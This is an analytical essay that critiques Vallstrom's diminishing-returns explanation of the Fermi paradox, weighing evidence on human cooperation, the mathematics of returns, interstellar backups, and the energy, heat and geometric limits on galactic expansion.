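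The experiment covers one city and one small favour, which people in a survey thought would take three minutes. Leigh and Leigh (2018), in *The Misaddressed Letter Experiment*, offer some support for its result, having found that households in more affluent neighbourhoods returned more wrongly addressed letters. But an earlier study in California found that drivers of expensive cars broke traffic law more often. Andreoni and colleagues answer that a car's value is an imprecise measure of wealth and that the rich can pay fines more easily. The point about fines is also a problem for Vallstrom. If money matters less to the rich, fixed penalties deter them less, so the diminishing returns that make it easier for them to be generous also make it easier for them to cheat wherever cooperation depends on punishment.

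### Larger stakes

Vallstrom draws further support from games in which experimenters vary the amount of money at stake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Vallstrom cites experiments in which players rejected unfair offers less often as the sum grew. Two of his sources, a 2011 experiment and a 2004 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), also found that proposers offered a smaller share of larger sums, although he notes that a 2019 meta-analysis conflicts with this. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, the share that people give away falls as the sum rises. Some experiments also find that people become less reluctant to lie as the reward for it increases.

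Vallstrom takes the smaller shares and more frequent lying at higher stakes as evidence that plenty encourages cooperation, although they first appear to suggest the opposite. A given sum means less to a richer person, so he treats becoming richer as equivalent to playing for smaller stakes, and people share more and lie less when the stakes are small. He interprets the ultimatum results similarly. People who reject a bad offer give up money to punish unfairness, and wealth makes that cost easier to bear. He also cites a study in which bystanders were more willing to pay a fixed price to punish antisocial behaviour when that price seemed low to them.

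This reading is reasonable if disputes stay the same size while wealth grows, but rich people and rich societies often bargain over larger stakes. If the stakes grow as fast as wealth, Vallstrom's reasoning implies no change in cooperation, and if they grow faster, it implies less cooperation. None of the stake-size results shows what a richer person would do, because they come from changing the prize rather than the player's wealth.

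Larger sums don't always make people less honest. The New Daily's *Would you return a lost wallet* (2019) describes an experiment in which research assistants handed "lost" wallets to staff at banks, hotels, museums and similar places. On average, 40 per cent of staff reported a wallet without money and 51 per cent reported one with money. In Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States, the difference was wider when the wallet held about $94. A fuller wallet is more tempting, but keeping it also does more harm to the owner. People evidently respond to more than their own gain, so it is risky to predict their behaviour from the size of that gain alone.

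### Cooperation, trust and violence over time

Evidence about whole societies comes from decades of laboratory games like the prisoner's dilemma. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, by Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, pooled studies of Americans from 1956 to 2017 (511 experiments, according to Salon's 2022 article *Surprisingly, studies find that Americans are actually becoming more cooperative*). When players could choose how much of a starting sum to give to a partner or group, the researchers measured cooperation as the percentage given, according to their supplementary materials. They had expected a decline, but Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* reports "a slight increase" among more than 63,000 participants.

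Most of those participants were college students, so the trend may not hold for Americans in general. In *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 254 studies with 29,249 participants from 1999 to 2019 and found that cooperation rose more than in the United States, and in a shorter time. Since China's economy also grew much faster, this pattern fits Vallstrom's prediction. But income, urbanisation, higher education and internet use all increased together, and the researchers regard all four as possible explanations. Giuliana Spadaro, who worked on the American study, suggests a different cause, that individualism may encourage trust and cooperation among strangers.

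Trust has not always risen with cooperation. Vallstrom suggests that the two may go together, and he charts how many people in 20 countries said between 1984 and 2022 that most people can be trusted. But Americans' trust in strangers fell over several decades while their cooperation in experiments rose. One possible reason is that people misjudge one another. Vallstrom cites a 2023 study by Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, which found that people around the world wrongly believe morality is declining. Mistaken distrust can still reduce cooperation, because people who expect to be cheated have less reason to cooperate.

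Records of violence cover a longer period. Vallstrom's charts of homicide rates in parts of western Europe run from 1525 to 2021, and he takes them as evidence that people have become less violent. His income figures begin in 1820, and world output per person has increased about fifteenfold since then. Industrial wealth cannot explain any fall in homicide before 1820, and European states were also building up courts and police over these centuries. Vallstrom acknowledges that war may follow a different pattern, citing a statistical study that could not establish a decline in war deaths per head. War is arguably a closer comparison than homicide for the behaviour of whole civilisations.

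### Whether wealth is the cause

In most of these data, cooperation could just as easily be producing wealth as resulting from it. People who trust one another can trade without expensive safeguards, and Andreoni and colleagues cite research suggesting that social tension can slow economic growth. Better schooling or more reliable courts could also raise both wealth and cooperation. A long rise in both does little to distinguish between these explanations.

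One result from the Dutch experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of money. The letters arrived at different points in the monthly pay cycle. Among poor households, the chance of returning a letter was about 8 percentage points lower for each week since the last payday. Rich households showed no such trend. The households' education and values presumably did not change between paydays, so lack of money is a plausible cause of the decline.

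This is good evidence that relief from hardship makes people more helpful, but much weaker evidence that cooperation keeps increasing once the hardship has gone. A household that no longer runs short of money before payday may have gained most of the benefit, and a further million euros might change its behaviour very little. If so, safety matters more than wealth, and a civilisation could reach the limit of the effect long before it could travel between stars.

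### From people to machines

Human generosity draws on sympathy, guilt and concern for reputation, and relies on institutions such as a postal service that delivers letters and courts that punish theft. A superintelligence might have none of these, and giving it more energy would not supply them. The relationship between income and well-being in humans reflects human needs and feelings, so it might not apply to a superintelligence either. A machine whose goal was to make as many copies of something as possible could value the billionth unit of matter as much as the first.

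Vallstrom relies on selection to make machines cooperative, and adds that long life might make them more cooperative than humans, since a patient mind gives more weight to future favours. Such cooperation would result from lifespan or design rather than wealth. He also allows that a machine's approach to cooperation could be "more discerning and complex" than a biological one, in which case the machine might cooperate only when it benefited from doing so. Researchers could test part of his prediction by giving otherwise identical AI agents different amounts of resources and comparing how they treat one another.

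The scales also differ enormously. The rich Dutch households had about 90 times the wealth of the poor ones, whereas a galaxy contains at least a hundred billion times as many stars as a single system. The favour in that experiment took three minutes, but a superintelligence that stayed in one system would be giving up nearly everything within its reach. However wealthy it already was, that would be a large sacrifice unless the additional stars were worth almost nothing to it.

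## When extra resources stop being worth the cost of expansion

How much another star is worth to a superintelligence depends on how its benefit grows with its resources. Let x be the number of stars it controls and f(x) the benefit it gets from them. Returns diminish, in the usual economic sense, when each additional star adds less to f(x) than the one before. If f(x) is the square root of x, for example, the first star adds 1, the second about 0.41 and the hundredth about 0.05.

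Expansion can still bring large gains when returns diminish in this sense. If the benefit of x stars is x^0.99, each star adds slightly less than the last, but a hundred billion stars bring about 78 billion times the benefit of one. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom gives the example of x − e^(−x), where the gain from an extra unit falls towards 1 but never below it. He also notes that introductory textbooks often use curves such as 4x − 0.1x², where units beyond 20 reduce the total benefit. All these curves show diminishing returns in the economic sense, so a civilisation with diminishing returns might stop at 20 stars or take the whole galaxy.

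### A stricter definition

Vallstrom therefore uses a narrower definition. A function f has diminishing returns in his sense if, for every positive whole number n, there is a constant C such that

f(x) ≤ C · x^(1/n) for all sufficiently large x.

The benefit must eventually grow no faster than a constant multiple of the nth root of x, for every n from 2 (the square root) upward. The constant may differ for each n.

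The idea comes from computer science, where a task counts as feasible if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. By this standard, a benefit of b is feasible with square-root returns, which require b² resources, but not with logarithmic returns, which require e^b, because e^b outgrows every fixed power of b. For instance, checking every setting of m on/off switches takes 2^m steps, so a computer a hundred billion times as powerful could handle only 36 more switches in the same time.

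The natural logarithm, ln x, meets the definition. Every positive number y is larger than its logarithm, so setting y = x^(1/n) gives (1/n) ln x < x^(1/n). Therefore ln x < n · x^(1/n), and the constant C = n works for every n. The square root fails at n = 3, because √x divided by the cube root of x is x^(1/6), which eventually exceeds any constant.

Vallstrom prefers this definition because of a theorem that no feasible amount of extra work can undo such returns. If f meets the definition, and extra work g turns any benefit y into at most D · y^k, where D is a constant and k a fixed whole number, then g(f(x)) also meets the definition.

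1. Choose any n. Since f meets the definition for the whole number kn, f(x) ≤ C · x^(1/(kn)) for large x.
2. Then g(f(x)) ≤ D · (C · x^(1/(kn)))^k = D · C^k · x^(1/n), so g(f(x)) meets the definition too.

Cubing a logarithmic benefit, for example, gives (ln x)³, which still grows more slowly than any root of x. Squaring a square-root benefit gives x, which is proportional to resources. A mind with square-root returns could therefore recover everything it had lost with a feasible amount of extra work, so Vallstrom concludes that its returns had not really diminished.

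The words "for all sufficiently large x" make the definition hard to apply to real stars, because x can grow without limit but the resources within any civilisation's reach are finite. Suppose a benefit would rise in direct proportion to the number of stars until a civilisation held every star it could reach, and would level off with any more. This benefit meets the definition, yet the civilisation would want every star within its reach.

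The opposite error is also possible. The function x^0.01 fails the definition, because the 101st root of x grows even more slowly. But a mind with this function would get only 29 per cent more benefit from a hundred billion stars than from one. With 1 + ln x, which meets the definition, it would get 26 times as much benefit as from one star. The first function overtakes the second only at around 10²⁸¹ stars.

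The definition also ignores constant multiples, so a trillion times ln x has diminishing returns just as ln x does. It therefore cannot be used to determine whether expanding to the next star is worthwhile. That requires comparing the benefits and drawbacks of expansion over the range a civilisation could actually reach.

### What a logarithm implies

Suppose that benefit per year is exactly ln x. Going from 50 billion to 100 billion stars then adds

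ln(100 billion) − ln(50 billion) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

which is exactly what going from one star to two adds.

| Expansion | Stars added | Benefit gained | Benefit per added star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.00069 |
| 50 billion to 100 billion | 50 billion | 0.69 | 0.000000000014 |

If the home system had to give up some benefit for every new star, the last column would determine when expansion stopped. A civilisation with x stars gains about 1/x from one more, so if each new star required it to give up a fixed benefit k, it would stop at about 1/k stars. If k were a thousandth of a unit of benefit, it would stop at about a thousand stars.

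Self-replicating probes remove that limit, because each new system provides the resources to settle another. Suppose every settled system uses 1 per cent of its resources for a century to settle one more. The civilisation loses about 0.01 units of benefit a year, or one unit in total. Once the new systems are in use, it gains 0.69 units a year and makes up the loss in about 18 months. The calculation is the same for one system as for 50 billion, because the number of systems contributing resources grows with the number to be settled. Travel delays the gain, and later doublings require longer journeys, but a patient mind would still find expansion worthwhile.

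Logarithmic returns therefore do not lead to restraint by themselves, which is a serious gap in Vallstrom's third link. The evidence for a logarithm at this scale is also weak. Most of the American happiness data cover annual incomes between $15,000 and $500,000, a range of only about five doublings, while going from one star to a hundred billion takes more than 36. Vallstrom also describes the returns to research as logarithmic, citing findings that research productivity is falling and that new work is becoming narrower and less disruptive. But those findings concern human science, and falling output per researcher fits many curves besides a logarithm.

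### What could stop the doublings

The benefit of extra resources may have a ceiling. A mind might have enough, or technology might reach a plateau beyond which more resources bring no new abilities, as the astrophysicist Robin Corbet proposes. If the benefit of having x stars is f(x) = x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1, then going from one star to two adds about 0.17, but going from 50 billion to 100 billion adds only 0.00000000001. Almost any other reason to stay at home would outweigh such a small gain.

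A gradual ceiling still needs that independent reason. On this curve, a civilisation with 50 billion stars that gave up 1 per cent of its resources would lose about a fiftieth of what it would gain by doubling them. Both amounts are tiny, but they have shrunk together, so the gain still exceeds the loss. Only a mind that was completely satisfied at some level of resources would gain nothing from expanding further.

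The independent reason could be danger. As Ivliev recounts, Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that unrestrained self-replicating probes could become an infection of the galaxy. Suppose each doubling carries a probability q of a disaster that sets the civilisation back to a single star. With logarithmic benefits, a civilisation that already holds x stars should take the gamble only if

(1 − q) · ln(2x) > ln x, or q < ln 2 / ln(2x).

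A civilisation with two stars should accept any risk below 50 per cent, one with a thousand stars any risk below 9 per cent, and one with 50 billion stars any risk below 2.7 per cent, so caution grows only slowly with size. A danger would stop a civilisation early only if it were quite likely or much worse than losing its colonies. Extinction would be much worse, and a mind that feared it might refuse even a very small risk. But staying at home also carries a risk of extinction, so the same fear could be a reason to expand.

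Distance is a simpler obstacle. A mind cannot power its computers directly from a star ten light-years away, and sending the energy home would waste much of it. If only usable resources count, distant stars add nothing to the mind's resources and bring it no benefit. Copies living near those stars could use them, but the original would have a reason to send copies only if it valued what they did there or if they could help it in some other way, such as by sending back discoveries.

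### Goals that do not level off

A mind that values the lives of its copies, or of any other beings it could create, can gain much more from expansion. If one mind's benefit grows with the natural logarithm of the number of stars it has, going from one star to a hundred billion adds about 25 units. If the same stars are divided among a hundred billion minds, the total benefit is a hundred billion times what one mind gets from a single star. Returns may therefore diminish sharply within each life while the total across lives stays proportional to the number of stars. The human data on income and well-being cover only returns within a life.

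For some goals, the benefit grows in proportion to the resources used. A mind that wanted as much happiness as possible, or as many copies of some product, would keep expanding as long as each new star yielded more resources than it took to acquire. Long life can also be such a goal, since a mind that runs at constant power lasts twice as long on twice the fuel. Vallstrom allows that some projects might not have diminishing returns. He suggests, very tentatively, that superintelligences preparing for the far future might interfere with the formation of stars or black holes to waste less energy.

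Even a slight linear interest in resources can eventually dominate. If the value of x stars is f(x) = ln x + x/1,000,000, the linear term is only a millionth of a unit at one star. Beyond a million stars, each additional star adds more to the linear term than to the logarithm. At a hundred billion stars, the linear term is 100,000 units and the logarithm is about 25. A civilisation that cared almost entirely about goals it could satisfy at home might therefore still fill the galaxy for the sake of a very minor one, provided that expansion required few resources.

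Vallstrom argues that old superintelligences do not follow utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness, because they would then have colonised Earth or intervened here to reduce suffering. He also argues that AI built from explicit rules might treat the Milky Way purely as a resource. In his view, the lack of any sign of this counts against that approach, while AI based on neural networks fits what we see.

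Both inferences assume that old superintelligences probably exist or have existed. Vallstrom uses the silence to work out what those minds value, so the inferences cannot then help explain the silence. A neural network could also learn a linear goal, so the method of construction offers little reassurance. Vallstrom's evolutionary account of morality does not rely on the silence, and it gives him a separate reason to expect that a superintelligence would help when another asked and helping took little effort, but would not try to manage everything in the universe. Selection might well favour such limited concern among minds that deal with one another, but a designer could still give a machine an unlimited goal.

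### Prestige and rational machines

Abundance may also fail to satisfy a desire for prestige, because prestige depends on having more than others. Popov argued in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant Science* in May 2026 that a rational AI would not expand for prestige or romance. In Ivliev's summary, civilisations hand decisions to AI because they become too complex for their members to manage strategically. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* adds conquest to the motives that Popov expects a rational AI to reject.

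Rudolf Albrecht anticipated part of this in a 1988 chapter. He argued that the technologies needed for space expansion could change people's motives for it, and that humans might end up as passengers in systems they had created.

Popov's argument complements Vallstrom's because it would remove the desire for prestige, which might persist despite diminishing returns. But Ivliev objects that rationality depends on goals. An AI whose makers wanted glory could pursue it efficiently, and would have no reason to think the project wasteful if it achieved what they wanted. People can hand over decisions about how to reach a goal without giving up the goal. For Popov's conclusion to hold, the makers or their machines would also have to stop caring about prestige, which better reasoning alone does not guarantee. Rivals might also seek resources for security rather than status, and a rational AI could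 have good reasons to join that race.

Ivliev accepts that AI might reject grand symbolic projects, but asks why it would refuse to make interstellar backups. A civilisation confined to one planetary system could lose everything to a war, a stellar event or a failure of its own AI. Backups in other systems could preserve its knowledge and biological heritage, study living worlds up close, spread computing across several stars and keep future options open.

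### How many backups are enough

The value of backups levels off much faster than a logarithm does. Suppose a civilisation sets up n independent sites, each with a probability p of preserving what it cares about. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each site has only a 10 per cent chance, p = 0.1 and the figures are as follows.

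| Sites | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 132 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1.1 million |

It takes 132 sites to bring the risk of total failure below one in a million. They would occupy a tiny share of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

Vallstrom uses the same formula but mistakenly describes the returns as logarithmic. A logarithm grows without limit, but these returns are a probability, which cannot exceed 1, and the gap below that ceiling shrinks exponentially as n rises. The number of sites required does grow logarithmically as the acceptable risk falls, with each tenfold reduction in risk taking about 22 more sites at p = 0.1. Correcting the mistake strengthens his case, because bounded returns give a civilisation even less reason to keep adding sites.

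Placing an enormous value on survival changes the number of worthwhile sites surprisingly little. If survival were worth a million billion times the resources needed for one site, a civilisation with these odds should stop at 306 sites, because the next one would improve its chance of survival too little to justify the resources.

The formula holds only if the sites fail independently. If a common cause, such as a design flaw or a pursuing enemy, has a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all, the chance of success cannot exceed 99 per cent, however many sites there are. Varying the designs and spacing the sites farther apart would then help more than adding more sites.

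The number of backup sites a civilisation needs also depends on how long they must last. Suppose each site independently has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a billion years. The civilisation then needs 132 sites to keep the risk of losing them all below one in a million. Without repairs, a site's chance of lasting two billion years is 1 per cent, and the same safety requires 1,375 sites. Over ten billion years it requires about 138 billion, more than one for each of a hundred billion stars. But if the survivors rebuild the full set of 132 every billion years, the risk over all ten billion years is only about one in 110,000. A civilisation whose sites can replace one another therefore needs far fewer of them than one that relies on passive archives.

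### When a backup is worth making

Ivliev expresses the case for backups as an inequality. A programme is rational, he argues, when

pV > c.

The letter p now has a different meaning from the one in the formula for sites.

- p is the probability, per billion years, of a catastrophe in one place that would destroy the civilisation or set it back to the beginning if it had no backup elsewhere.
- V is the long-term value that the civilisation places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage.
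- c is the cost of the programme as a fraction of the civilisation's total energy budget.

The comparison works only if V and c are in the same units and all three quantities cover the same period. Suppose V = 1 means that a civilisation would give up its entire energy budget for the period to avoid the catastrophe. Ivliev's programme of one small probe a year for 10,000 years would require a total of 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. A civilisation that used 10¹⁶ watts would use that much in 45 seconds. As a share of its budget for the whole 10,000 years, c is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The programme would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe over that period exceeded one in seven billion.

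Besides the kinetic energy, a civilisation would need resources to build the probes, slow them down and keep them working. Even if the total were a million times the kinetic energy, the threshold would still be only one in 7,000. A civilisation with any serious worry about its future would probably exceed that, so the resources required are by themselves a weak reason for a powerful civilisation to make no backups.

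Ivliev's inequality does, however, treat the backups as certain to work and incapable of causing harm. Let r be the probability that they would save what the civilisation values if its home were lost, and q the probability that the programme itself causes an equally bad catastrophe. If both risks are small, the condition becomes approximately

(pr − q) · V > c.

If q is as large as pr, no value of V can justify the programme, because a civilisation that cares more about survival also has more to lose from its own probes. According to Universe Today, a probe would carry the knowledge, and possibly the biological material, that an advanced AI would need to rebuild its civilisation from scratch. A machine capable of that could also build a rival. Ivliev proposes reducing the danger by limiting how often probes copy themselves, checking them locally and giving them conditions for shutting down.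 Strict limits lower q, but they may also lower r, because an archive must be able to build things to restart a civilisation.

The argument also assumes that a copy preserves what matters to the original mind. A mind that wanted its knowledge or values to survive could gain a great deal from a successor at another star, but it would gain nothing if it cared only about its own continued operation.

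Where the condition holds, it justifies expanding to a limited number of sites, not throughout the galaxy. Even a million civilisations with 132 sites each would occupy only about one star in 760, so they could easily have missed the solar system. In Ivliev's own scenario, however, each successful probe builds two or three others, and the total reaches between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. Safety would not justify so many sites at the odds used here, but curiosity might, since each living world would offer something new to learn.

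Backups could also make backups of their own. If all the copies count one another as backups, the total can stay at 132 sites. But if the copy at each new site makes 132 backups of its own, five rounds produce 40 billion sites, and a sixth would need more stars than the galaxy has. To avoid this, copies whose radio messages take years to arrive would have to trust that the others still existed and still shared their aims. The more the copies diverged, the more reason each would have to make its own backups.

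## Limits on growth from geometry, energy and technology

Even a civilisation that gained from every doubling could not keep doubling at a steady rate, because each new round of settlement requires longer journeys. Waste heat, scarce energy and the limits of technology might slow it further. These limits can explain the Fermi paradox only if they stop a civilisation before it fills the galaxy.

### Why settlement cannot stay exponential

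Suppose a civilisation has settled every star within a distance r of home, and its frontier moves outwards at speed v. The settled volume is (4/3)πr³, and it grows by 4πr²v a year. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the growth rate:

4πr²v ÷ (4/3)πr³ = 3v / r.

The rate falls as the sphere grows. A frontier moving at the speed of light adds 10 per cent a year at a radius of 30 light-years, 1 per cent at 300 and 0.1 per cent at 3,000. A civilisation that needed 1 per cent more stars every year would therefore fall behind after spreading 300 light-years, even at the speed of light, and after only 30 light-years at a tenth of that speed.

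Colin McInnes named this limit the "light cage" in 2002. The faster a civilisation grows, the sooner it reaches the limit. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) applied the idea to forecasts of human population in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Humanity reached the limit around 2500 in the forecasts with the fastest growth, and never reached it in those where population declined.

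Vallstrom makes the same point with stars along a line. However many probes a settled star sends to the next one along, only one can find it unclaimed. Two can succeed from the home star, which has an unclaimed neighbour on each side. The number of settled stars therefore goes 1, 3, 5, 7 rather than 1, 2, 4, 8.

Vallstrom also argues from computer science. Suppose settlements could keep doubling, and a civilisation wanted to check every setting of m on/off switches. Each settlement could split its problem into two, one with the next switch on and one with it off, and pass these to two new settlements, so the work would take only about m rounds. Problems that most computer scientists consider infeasible would become easy, which he takes as a sign that endless doubling is absurd.

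Vallstrom also infers that evolution need not favour very fast reproduction, because most of the extra copies would have nowhere to go. This limits how many copies are worth making but doesn't slow the frontier.

A frontier that moves at a constant speed can fill a galaxy quickly. The Milky Way's disc is about 1,000 light-years thick, so a civilisation that has spread much further than that grows mainly sideways, and the number of stars it has reached rises with the square of time. Expanding from the centre at a tenth of light speed, it would need about 146,000 years to double that number for the last time, compared with 70 years for a doubling at 1 per cent annual growth. But it would still reach the edge, 50,000 light-years away, in 500,000 years.

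Travelling from star to star adds little distance. Vallstrom's settlement algorithm repeatedly picks the unsettled star with the shortest route home through stars already settled. In tests on a simulated galaxy, the route to the last star was less than 1 per cent longer than a straight line. The geometric limit therefore rules out endless exponential growth but does not explain an unsettled galaxy.

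### Energy

A civilisation whose energy use keeps growing will run short of energy at home long before it has crossed the galaxy. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶. If energy use grows at 1 per cent a year, it will match the Sun's whole output in

ln(4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 3,100 years.

Kardashev, who started from the lower energy use of 1964, calculated 3,200 years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that AI could greatly shorten the time by raising growth in electricity demand from 3 to 15 per cent a year. The table applies the same two formulas to several growth rates.

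| Annual growth | Time until energy use matches the Sun's output | Radius at which even a light-speed frontier falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,100 years | 300 light-years |
| 2% | 1,500 years | 150 light-years |
| 3% | 1,000 years | 100 light-years |
| 15% | 200 years | 20 light-years |

The projected date depends little on the starting figure. If humanity used a hundred times as much power today, its consumption, growing at 1 per cent a year, would match the Sun's output only 460 years sooner. The growth rate matters much more, and past rates are a poor guide to future ones. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) note in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* that a 1975 forecast assumed growth of 7 per cent a year, whereas more recent estimates are around 2 per cent. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for AI cover barely a decade of data-centre construction, so they give little support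 to a projection over two centuries.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues argue that the Kardashev scale is best understood as a "luminosity limit", the most energy a civilisation could collect from starlight within a given region. No civilisation that relies on starlight can reach it, because every conversion of energy wastes some. A civilisation that drew energy from the matter of stars could exceed it, since a star like the Sun turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime. Vidal has suggested that some pairs of stars in which one pulls matter from the other might be living or technological systems, which he calls "stellivores".

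But mass is limited too. If humanity's energy use reached the Sun's full output and kept growing at 1 per cent a year, converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would meet demand for about another 2,600 years.

Such a limit applies to power and does not automatically limit expansion. Haqq-Misra and colleagues compared ten earlier scenarios for human civilisation 1,000 years from now. In eight of them, the civilisation uses resources beyond Earth. One extends as far as Neptune on a third more energy than humanity uses today. Only one scenario, in which artificial intelligences expand into space, uses more energy than the sunlight reaching Earth. The scenarios show that expansion and heavy energy use need not go together, but they are weak evidence about ancient machines because all ten begin with present-day Earth and keep humans and the biosphere in existence.

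### Waste heat

A civilisation might overheat its planet long before it could use all its star's light. Nearly all the energy people use eventually becomes heat. This heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre over Earth's surface, far less than the 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases humans have added. But it would grow with energy use, even if every power station stopped emitting carbon dioxide.

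Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming by balancing the heat a planet gains against the heat it radiates. If Q is the waste heat and F is the sunlight the planet absorbs, both in watts per square metre, its temperature rises from T₀ by

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1].

For Earth, T₀ is 288 kelvin (15 °C) and F is about 238. The fourth root appears because a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a hotter planet sheds heat much faster.

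Balbi and Lingam consider warming of 6 °C, which might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and of about 42 °C, which could make a planet lose much of its water. By their equation, waste heat of about 20 and 172 watts per square metre would cause these two levels of warming. At 1 per cent annual growth from today's level, waste heat would reach those amounts in about 620 and 840 years. Technology that produced a tenth as much waste heat would delay each date by only 230 years.

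Solar power causes less warming, because most of the light it captures would have heated the planet anyway. The extra heat comes from panels absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. But the supply is limited to the sunlight that reaches the planet, which corresponds to about 1.12 on the continuous Kardashev scale.

Balbi and Lingam also conclude that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable at between 0.85 and 0.9 on that scale, which seems too low. A value of 0.9 means only 2 watts of waste heat per square metre, and by their own temperature equation that would warm the planet by about 0.6 °C. The 42 °C threshold corresponds to about 1.09. The correction does not change the broader conclusion that energy use on a planet cannot grow for thousands of years at anything like recent rates.

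Balbi and Lingam argue that a civilisation approaching the heat limit could destroy itself, stop growing, or move its energy use into space or onto lifeless worlds. The danger is greatest for living things that need liquid water. Machines might tolerate a much hotter planet, or leave it and radiate their heat from structures with a far larger surface area. The heat limit is therefore at least as much a reason for a superintelligence to leave its planet as to stay small.

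### The sustainability solution

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) proposes that exponential or other fast growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species. A civilisation would then either grow slowly, and perhaps not have reached Earth yet, or grow quickly and collapse. It could collapse on its home planet or only after settling a whole galaxy, perhaps leaving ruins that nobody has found. On this view, the lack of observed extraterrestrials is evidence against fast-growing civilisations but not against extraterrestrials in general.

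As evidence from human history, they cite Easter Island, where researchers believed that resource exhaustion had caused or worsened a population collapse, and the !Kung San of the Kalahari, whose population did not grow exponentially. They also note that world population growth is slowing. In *The Grass of the Universe*, Likavčan (2025) connects the proposal with ecological economics, which treats the economy as something like a metabolism that must maintain itself within physical limits. He concludes that lasting civilisations would probably keep their economies steady or shrink them, and might be too occupied with maintaining their planets to do anything conspicuous.

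The solution works only if civilisations that stop growing at home also stop sending ships. Wright, Mullan and colleagues argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that a sustainable civilisation need not stop sending them. They imagine a civilisation with a stable population, no further technological progress, and ships that travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light for no more than about 33 light-years. Each settled system launches one ship every 10,000 years.

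A voyage takes about 100,000 years, during which the home system can launch ten ships. In that time the stars drift past one another at speeds similar to the ships', which brings unsettled stars within range. The settlements mix through the galaxy like a gas, so an outer ring of colonies cannot enclose the older ones. Wright and colleagues estimate that even this civilisation would fill the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years, at most a tenth of the galaxy's age. Sustainability would help it expand, because long-lived settlements have more time to launch ships.

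Growth would have to be extraordinarily slow to explain an unsettled galaxy. A civilisation that started from one star five billion years ago would hold a hundred billion today if it had doubled its number of stars only once every 137 million years. A shortage of resources on the home planet would not obviously prevent launches that rare.

Haqq-Misra and Baum also overstate the growth that Hart's argument requires. They say it assumes exponential expansion, but the passage they quote from Hart describes a sphere whose radius increases at a tenth of light speed. The volume of such a sphere grows with the cube of time, so its percentage growth rate falls every year.

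Collapse is a more promising explanation than slow growth, but it has to happen before a civilisation has independent settlements around several stars. After that, one settlement can fail without bringing down the rest. In the light cage argument, reaching the limit ruins them all because they share an economy. Wright and colleagues doubt that settlements whose radio messages take years to arrive could depend on one another so closely. They also question why reaching a limit would cause a permanent collapse rather than slower growth.

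Self-replicating probes would make even an early collapse a weaker explanation for the absence of visible superintelligences. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that such probes could continue their mission after their makers had died. Judging by humanity's progress, he estimates that a civilisation could build them within 200 to 500 years of becoming technologically advanced. If he is right, collapse could explain the absence only if it came within a few centuries nearly every time. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody has built a machine that can copy itself unattended from raw materials.

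One could still object that a civilisation with enough resources would have no reason to send out colonists. Wright and colleagues reply that colony ships could never carry enough people to relieve overcrowding, so any launches would have other motives. They compare this with European colonisation, which they attribute mainly to the spread of ships that could cross oceans. The comparison is imperfect, because European colonists expected to gain land, trade or freedom within their lifetimes, whereas a voyage of 100,000 years offers its senders almost nothing. But the objection now depends on what civilisations want rather than on what they can sustain.

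Vallstrom also rejects unsustainability as an explanation. He regards pollution and nuclear war as failures of cooperation, which he expects selection to correct as societies develop. That is too optimistic for any single species, because selection can act among civilisations only after some have failed. But his theory requires old societies to survive these dangers, so he cannot combine it with an explanation in which most societies perish.

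### Corbet's mundane galaxy

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet applies a principle of "radical mundanity", which favours the least extraordinary explanation that physics allows. He supposes that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, all more advanced than humanity, but that none has made a leap comparable to the discovery of electricity. In his account, their technology has levelled off well below what a Dyson sphere would require, and they may have no use for that much power anyway.

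These civilisations could still send probes, but Corbet suggests they would stop because each new discovery would be less interesting than the last, while the danger of creating vast numbers of intelligent machines would remain. After meeting enough civilisations with much the same technology as its own, an explorer would decide that another meeting was not worth the risk.

In his illustrative model, 100,000 civilisations are spread evenly through the galaxy, and each loses interest after meeting 100 others. A civilisation exploring at a thousandth of the speed of light would meet that many in about 1.85 million years, by which time it would have travelled roughly 1,800 light-years and covered 0.1 per cent of the galaxy. With only 10,000 civilisations, it would need 5.7 million years and would travel about 5,900 light-years.

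The model explains why no single civilisation explores the whole galaxy, but not why none has explored the solar system. If 100,000 civilisations each explore 0.1 per cent of the galaxy, an average star lies within the range of 100 of them. Even if one explorer's findings satisfied every civilisation it met, so that none of the others sent probes, about a thousand separate explorations would still cover the galaxy, and one of them would probably include the Sun.

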